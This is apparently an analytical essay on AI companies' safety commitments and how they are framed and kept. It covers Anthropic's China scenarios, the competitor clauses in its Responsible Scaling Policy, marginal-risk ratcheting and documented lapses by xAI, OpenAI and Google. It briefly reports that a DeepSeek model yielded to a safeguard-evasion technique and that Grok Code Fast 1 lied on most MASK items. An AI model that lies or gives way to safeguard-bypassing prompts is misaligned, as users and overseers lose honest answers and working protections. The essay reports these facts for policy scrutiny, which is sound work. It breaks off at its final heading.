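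These claims are more consistent than they look, since OpenAI could have been more careful than Google, and Anthropic and xAI more careful than OpenAI. But two people who helped build OpenAI came to believe that it could not be trusted. If they were right, good intentions at a company's founding are a poor guide to its later conduct, including at their own new companies. Otherwise, they had less reason to start competitors. Amodei admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

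### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

When American companies make the argument about China, they compare countries as well as developers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about what the world might look like in 2028, presents the argument most fully.

In the first scenario, the United States stops Chinese developers from smuggling advanced chips and from renting them in foreign data centres. It also stops "distillation attacks", in which developers use fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI. In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only months behind. China's government quickly deploys them across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI infrastructure abroad.

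Anthropic thinks the first scenario is achievable because China is short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The paper gives two reasons for wanting the United States to lead. The first is that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and repression, and better AI would let it repress people with fewer human enforcers. The second is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

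Anthropic warns that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects the talks to go best while America has a large lead.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Anthropic was addressing policymakers who already partly agreed with it. According to Anthropic, many in Congress and the Trump administration had championed such controls, and the White House had issued a memo on distillation.

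Critics reply that describing the competition this way speeds it up. In what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*, steps one country takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which then arms itself in response. The paper gives a small example. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, a Chinese analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". In an assurance game, a country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. An American plan to widen the US lead gives China little reason for that confidence.

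In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a larger lead makes the leader safer, while greater enmity between teams makes it less safe. Anthropic could cite the first effect in its defense. But if an effort to double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5.

A lead over China would also leave American companies racing each other. In the first scenario, all the leading labs are in the United States. If close competition tempts companies to skip precautions, it can do so among these labs too. The paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, but none of these would make an American company use its lead to slow down.

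Anthropic avoids the inflammatory word "race", objecting that it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese leader who believed him would find it hard to accept being behind.

It is unclear how much the framing matters. China launched major programmes to build up its chip industry years before the export controls, as Anthropic points out, so it would probably have competed anyway. The Chinese analyst's remark is one person's reaction to a powerful American model, so it doesn't show how papers like Anthropic's affect Chinese policy. The critics have identified a plausible harm that the paper leaves out, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefits of a lead.

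### Who can be right?

If two rivals each claim to be more careful than the other, at most one of them is right by any single measure. A Chinese official who fears American military dominance could make the same argument with the names swapped. In a larger field, everyone except the least careful party can truthfully point to someone worse, but the argument requires a party to be more careful than whoever would lead without it.

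Anthropic claims less than its critics sometimes suggest. It told Fortune (2025) that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". This modest claim is easier to believe, but it weakens the case for Anthropic being in the race. If an equally careful company would otherwise lead, Anthropic leading instead would not make AI any safer, and its presence would have to be justified by its influence on others.

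Even a series of ever more careful entrants can increase the danger. Suppose the first laboratory would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time if it led, the second 25%, the third 20% and the fourth 15%, and that all those in the race are equally likely to lead. The result depends on how much haste each new entrant causes:

| Laboratories in the race | Average risk before haste | Total if each entry adds 4 points | Total if each entry adds 2 points |
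|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

At 4 points per entry, every entrant makes things worse despite being the most careful so far, whereas at 2 points every entrant helps.

No one knows which column is closer to the truth, because history cannot be rerun without OpenAI or Anthropic. There is some reason to expect a substantial effect. In Gan's model of the race, each laboratory races harder when more join, and Musk founded both OpenAI and xAI to compete with the leaders. A company that leaves this effect, a, out of its reasoning ignores the main objection to its existence.

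### Judging one's own case

The third premise requires people to compare themselves with an imagined alternative, and they are not impartial about either. People often excuse questionable conduct by imagining how much worse things could have been, according to work by Daniel Effron and colleagues described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. No one can check what would have happened, so people can imagine whatever suits them. This applies to the claim that a worse company would otherwise have led.

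*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes two ways psychologists measure moral hypocrisy. Some look for people who do what they consider wrong, while others look for people who judge an act more harshly when someone else does it, which is closer to a double standard.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports the best-known experiments of the first kind. The researchers asked female undergraduates to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task had a positive consequence, such as a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 took the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the researchers suggested flipping a coin, and 10 of 20 did so in private. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had flipped fairly and followed the result, nine or more would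 have got the better task only about 1% of the time.

These studies had only 80 participants in all, but the coin result has held up. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports online versions with 1,151 people, who decided who would do a 5-minute arithmetic task and who would do a 20-minute one. In the two studies where participants flipped their own coins, 68% and 69% of those who chose the coin took the shorter task. If the coins were fair, more than a third of the people who lost the toss ignored the result. Participants whom the researchers had led to feel morally superior to others cheated just as much in private as the rest.

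It is less clear whether such people fool themselves. In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014), people let a coin decide only when they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew what they were doing. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson's group found that making participants more self-aware led them to act more fairly if they were already thinking about moral standards. If they were not, they adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour. This is a reason for a company to write down its safety rules before it knows what it would have to give up to follow them.

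Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno studied the second kind of hypocrisy in 2007. Their participants could assign an easy and a tedious task by a fair random procedure or simply choose for themselves. About 88% took the easy task without using the procedure, according to Northeastern University (2007). They judged their own behavior less harshly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. Participants also judged unfair strangers who supposedly shared a trivial trait with them no more harshly than they judged themselves.

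A much larger replication, with 610 participants instead of 76, did not confirm the 2007 result. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) had participants estimate the number of dots on a screen, then randomly labelled each of them an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". Participants generally rated members of the other group as no less fair than themselves or their own group, and only those who identified strongly with their group favoured it. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans did judge political opponents' choices as less fair, although the task had nothing to do with politics. Bias between groups may therefore depend on a real rivalry. That would make it more relevant to competing companies and countries than the 2007 study alone suggests, though none of the experiments tested companies or countries.

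Organisations could be better or worse than individuals at judging themselves. They have lawyers, boards and written policies, and dissenting staff can object before a decision is final. But Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*, argue that people sometimes act unfairly out of loyalty to their group. An employee with no selfish motive may therefore still defend the company's exemption. According to *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments* (2024), observers also judge wrongdoing more leniently when they or their group benefit. An AI company's staff and investors benefit a great deal from its decision to continue developing AI, so they may judge that decision leniently.

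The experiments justify discounting what any company or government says about its own carefulness. They cannot show that a particular one is wrong.

### When different rules are fair

The best defence of an exemption is that the parties differ. If one developer has strong safeguards and another has almost none, or if voters and courts can restrain one government but not another, applying the same rule to both may be unfair and unsafe. A party that relies on such a difference should be able to support it with independent evidence.

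For safeguards, that means giving every developer's models the same tests, run by someone none of them controls. CAISI's comparison is a start, but it covered misuse and is little evidence of whether a developer could lose control of its AI. CAISI also belongs to one of the two competing governments. The count of 3 Chinese labs in 13 measures publication, and a company can test without publishing, as xAI's adviser said it had done with Grok 4. Conduct that requires a sacrifice is better evidence than either the comparison or the count. Anthropic, for example, gave up potential customers when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

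Political accountability is harder to measure. Amodei argues that democracies should lead, but he also wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop its agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance. By his own account, some of the protections that would justify trusting America do not exist yet. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one check on a company, and says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. The trust would be much stronger evidence that such checks work if it had blocked a release that Anthropic's managers wanted.

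An exemption must also be relevant to the difference used to justify it. Democratic institutions affect what a government does with powerful AI, but a democracy can lose control of a badly tested model as easily as a dictatorship can. Accountability might therefore justify selling chips to one country and not another, but it cannot justify skipping safety tests.

Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for every model above a threshold of computing power, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, including Anthropic's. A careful developer should find such a rule easier to meet than its less careful rivals do. If a developer insists it is careful but prefers an exemption to a common test, outsiders have a reason to doubt its claim.

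The case against China is harder to settle this way, because Anthropic's political objection would remain even if every Chinese lab published its tests and matched American refusal rates. Amodei does describe a way to resolve that objection, in which a coalition of democracies shares chips among its members and gradually admits other countries that meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China's government would therefore have to change how it rules before its developers could benefit.

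## Safety policies that give way when competitors do less

A company with a *competitor clause* in its safety policy promises strong safeguards only as long as its rivals have them too. The opposite is a *unilateral commitment*, which holds whatever rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had a competitor clause since the first version in 2023, and each major rewrite has made Anthropic's promises depend more on its rivals.

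### From emergency exception to general rule

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards Anthropic would need at each. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause, with one narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to do so. A competitor that merely tested less than Anthropic would not have qualified as such an emergency.

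The condition in the second version, from October 2024, was much easier to meet. It applied if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and it said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

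The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic continued to describe the policy in absolute terms. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this language and the commitment to pause that it implied. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

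The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry is widest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and to assess its models' alignment and publish the results. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. This would probably require roughly what RAND calls Security Level 4, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by state-level attackers.

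Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It still promises at least its current ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters that block dangerous requests. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitments were already conditional in principle, because of the footnote. But under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

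In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It now says it changed its mind because of a collective action problem: if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up its promise in anticipation of what its rivals might do.

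Anthropic recommends rules that it won't follow alone. By the test used for other cases, this is a double standard only if Anthropic denies its rivals the same excuse, for example by attacking a competitor for ignoring the recommendations while ignoring them itself.

### When rivals' conduct binds Anthropic

An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

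In one scenario, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The commitment can therefore run out before the safety work is done. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, considers anything over two months a significant lead, and needs nine months to make its model safe. If it stops while its rivals continue at the same pace, the commitment expires after six months, with three months of safety work still to do.

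In another scenario, competitors have strong safety measures. This scenario applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that argument.

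In the remaining scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", at least one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. This promise also applies to models that are not highly capable.

None of this obliges Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In that position it has no lead to give up for safety, and it can't show that everyone else is being careful. The pressure to cut corners is also likely to be greatest then, as the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

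### Later versions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that the appendix does not stop it from pausing in other situations, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. An outsider can't check whether a company has strongly considered something, so this is closer to a statement of intent than a safety commitment. In November, Anthropic did delay its next training run by at least six weeks in a situation outside the appendix's scenarios, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

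The Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show fully unredacted reports only to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three scenarios from version 3.0 and their triggers unchanged.

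Version 3.4 was still current on 12 November, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was then considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. At the end of the month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several new voluntary measures as steps Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time", so the company had probably not yet written them into the policy.

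Anthropic has changed its definition of a highly capable model more than the scenarios themselves. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July a threshold for automated research had taken over, and Anthropic can meet it in two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
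- It observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. If the resources and efficiency behind models normally improve 9-fold in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity.

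Zinner reports that Anthropic told US regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still evaluating the implications. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

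The scenarios for highly capable models may therefore soon matter in practice. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so it is unclear whether the company is about to have a highly capable model as the appendix defines it. Even if it is, it has to delay only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor is careful. Either kind of evidence is hard to get from outside a rival company.

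### Clauses at other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

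OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken existing requirements, while the scenarios in Anthropic's appendix can only add requirements for Anthropic. This difference doesn't make Anthropic's policy stricter, because Anthropic had already moved its most demanding safeguards out of its own commitments.

A year before Anthropic, Google DeepMind took a similar approach. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Read literally, this means Meta's model may no longer count as dangerous once a rival has released an equally capable one, in which case Meta would not need to invoke an exception.

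The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Clause | Trigger | What the company may or must do | What it must disclose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Its regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
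| Competitors have strong measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can | Its regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence of a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Its regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
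| Anthropic's marginal-risk rule | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic partly relies on rivals' risk to justify continuing | Continue | How it compares with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to obtain regulation | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust too, if the argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Confirmed release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Weaken requirements, but stay more protective than the rival | The adjustment, and information to support the claim of stronger safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

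Anthropic's appendix does not separately require the company to announce when a scenario begins or ends, so outsiders may not know which promises are in force.

### Three companies waiting for each other

Suppose three companies each promise to use strong safeguards if they have strong evidence that the other two do. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong measures.

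If all three companies have strong safeguards and can see each other's, every condition is met and all of them have to keep their safeguards. None has to adopt safeguards if all three lack them, because no condition is met. Both situations are stable, and all three companies are keeping their word in both.

If only A and B have strong safeguards, the result depends on who acts first. C has evidence that both its rivals are careful, so it must adopt strong safeguards too. But A and B can see that C is careless, so they are free to drop theirs. If C acts first, all three end up with strong safeguards, but if A or B drops its safeguards first, C no longer has to adopt them.

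Missing evidence favours the unsafe outcome. Suppose all three companies have strong safeguards, and each has a 90% chance of getting strong evidence about any one rival during a year. Each company needs evidence about two rivals, so there are six pieces of evidence in all. If their chances are independent, all six turn up with probability

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

There is therefore a 47% chance that at least one company is released from its promise, even though no company has done anything wrong. A released company may keep its safeguards anyway, but its promise no longer requires it to. With five companies there are 20 pieces of evidence, and the chance that all of them turn up falls to 12%.

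If all the companies are careless, a lack of evidence about their rivals won't change that, because each company has to act only when it has positive evidence that its rivals are careful. Mistaken evidence would rarely help either. If a company has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any one rival is careful, it has only a 1 in 400 chance of making that mistake about both of its rivals.

A shared inspector would help a lot. If one inspector assessed each company, with the same 90% chance of success, and sent the verdict to everyone, the three companies would need only three verdicts, and the chance of getting all of them would be 73%. It would also help if each company had to act when any one rival was careful, because a single company with a unilateral commitment could then trigger the other two's promises. If each company waits for all the others, one unilateral commitment isn't enough,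 because the remaining two are still waiting for each other. Anthropic's upleveling promise needs only one rival to trigger it, but doesn't require a delay.

The example also shows why the change in Anthropic's starting point matters so much. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it found a rival that lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic is free to continue without the stronger safeguards when it doesn't know what its rivals have in place. The difference would be much smaller if companies could see each other's safeguards perfectly.

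### How marginal risk can lower the standard

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to the risk rivals' models already pose. It can be small even when the total risk is large. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems impose risk anyway.

Companies have a good reason to relax their safeguards when competitors do less. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from a careless competitor's model, strict filters on a careful company's model may mostly annoy legitimate users. But each company's release becomes part of the baseline for the next company.

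Suppose the safeguards of companies A, B and C each block 90% of dangerous requests, and attackers use whichever model blocks the fewest. Each company considers it acceptable to raise the attackers' success rate by up to 5 percentage points.

| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Attackers succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| C weakens its safeguards | 90% | 90% | 85% | 15% |
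| A weakens its safeguards | 80% | 90% | 85% | 20% |
| B weakens its safeguards | 80% | 75% | 85% | 25% |
| A restores its safeguards | 90% | 75% | 85% | 25% |

The success rate has risen from 10% to 25%, though no company has added more than 5 points. Each company's own rule would have forbidden it from going straight from 90% to 75%.

The last step shows why this process works like a ratchet. Each weakening of safeguards looks nearly harmless, but they are hard to restore. When A restores its safeguards completely and B does not, the attackers use B's model. Judged by marginal risk, A's effort achieved nothing, so A has little reason to make it.

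OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival would stop the ratchet here. After C drops to 85%, A could weaken its safeguards but would have to keep them above 85%, so C's model would remain the easiest to misuse and the success rate would stay at 15%. The requirement works only if A can measure C's safeguards accurately, and it doesn't constrain C.

Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure and approval. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks rivals already impose. If this marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to continue, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its risk report. These rules would make it easier to see when companies weaken their safeguards in response to one another, but Anthropic doesn't set a level of total risk above which it would stop using marginal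 risk to justify continuing. One remedy would be to measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first company weakened its safeguards.

### Was version 3.0 a retreat?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, acknowledges that its biggest change was to move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. Williams and Freund describe his defence as resting partly on the collective action problem and partly on the incentives that the old thresholds created. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. Anthropic therefore had a reason to avoid the declaration, and avoiding it could have misled the public about the risk.

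The November announcement is consistent with this argument, since Anthropic declared that it had met an important threshold when less was at stake. But it had redefined that threshold twice since February, and it made the declaration in a prospectus for a public share offering, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Anthropic might have made the declaration under the old policy too.

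The claim that a unilateral pause would not help is also questionable. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone brings part of the benefit of a common rule. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable but still justified releasing the model.

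Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented the old promise than about the new policy. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the commitment to pause was binding, and that Anthropic had given them this impression and failed to correct it. The text of version 2.2 supports the critics, because a reader who saw a "public commitment" on the first page could reasonably assume that it didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic had disclosed the exception, but a company that wants credit for a promise should make its conditions as prominent as the promise.

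The dispute was still going in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when safety could not be assured. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with his own list of decisions, including a delay to the Mythos model and strict filters on biology. thezvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back, but they don't replace the old promise, because Anthropic made them case by case and could decide differently next time.

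Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, give its reasons and offer something else in return. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow.

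This argument is strongest if Anthropic would never have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but promising one can still be worthwhile. A company that would be publicly embarrassed by breaking a promise has more reason to prepare its safeguards in time, even if it would probably break the promise under enough pressure. Anthropic also had options between promising an indefinite pause and promising nothing. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. Anthropic could also have promised pauses of a fixed length, which would limit what it could lose to a rival.

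Anthropic replaced the old promise with risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. The reports cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement because a model can be dangerous before its release. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But the goals are not binding, and Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

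Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Eleven companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Amodei believes that companies imitate each other. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If Anthropic has that much influence, its rivals may also copy its decision to drop a promise.

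The law limits this danger only partly. Safety frameworks like Anthropic's helped shape legislation in California, New York and the EU, but Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Calvin calls that document weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, since only common rules would solve it. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

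## How far companies have kept their safety commitments

When Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, it announced the change and gave its reasons, so anyone could compare the new promises with the old ones. Other companies have done less than a promise seemed to require without withdrawing it. Some of these lapses are much easier to defend than others.

### Five kinds of failure

A company can miss a deadline, read its promise narrowly, publish a report late or not at all, break a clear rule, or change the text of a promise without telling anyone. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several such cases documented by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She writes on behalf of the group, which is one side in these disputes, but she also reports how companies replied.

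xAI missed a deadline. It had promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy, which was due in February 2025, but the draft it released that month consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher reports no explanation from the company. A late document may seem a minor fault, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before it had a finished policy.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the company promised in its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards,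 but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading, it could not show that the model fell outside the rule. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's interpretation stood.

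On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer, without publishing a report of new evaluations. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises new evaluations in its policy when an update brings "a material increase in performance", which this seems to be. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

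A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. The timing doesn't prove this, but if she is right, people used a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. If Google did test the model before release, it kept its promise to evaluate but left the public without the results.

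xAI broke the clearest rule. Its August 2025 policy ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models, and she points out that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

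An unannounced edit is the hardest failure to catch, because someone has to compare the new text with a saved copy of the old one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy. If Google did not announce this change, it also broke its Seoul promise to publish changes with its reasons. But Google had publicly warned in February 2025 that it might adopt some safeguards only if others did, so the case may be closer to an open revision.

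### Scores for the White House commitments

Single cases don't show how often commitments fail. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this for the White House commitments by scoring all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

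In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the four authors scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. All four then settled the rest together. Two people awarding points at random, at the rate found in the final results, would agree about half the time, so the agreement was better than chance but far from complete. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

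The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had just five months to show results. The averages varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks or other marks of origin for AI audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
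| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% |

The score for watermarks overstates how well the companies kept this commitment. Eight of the sixteen received full marks because they do not develop models that produce audio or images. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

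Security of model weights was the weakest area by either figure. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points for security in the paper's text but full marks in its detailed results. Apart from Palantir, only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

Companies also reported selectively. All sixteen described what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

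The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. Measuring their effect would require knowing what the companies would have done without them.

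### What public documents can prove

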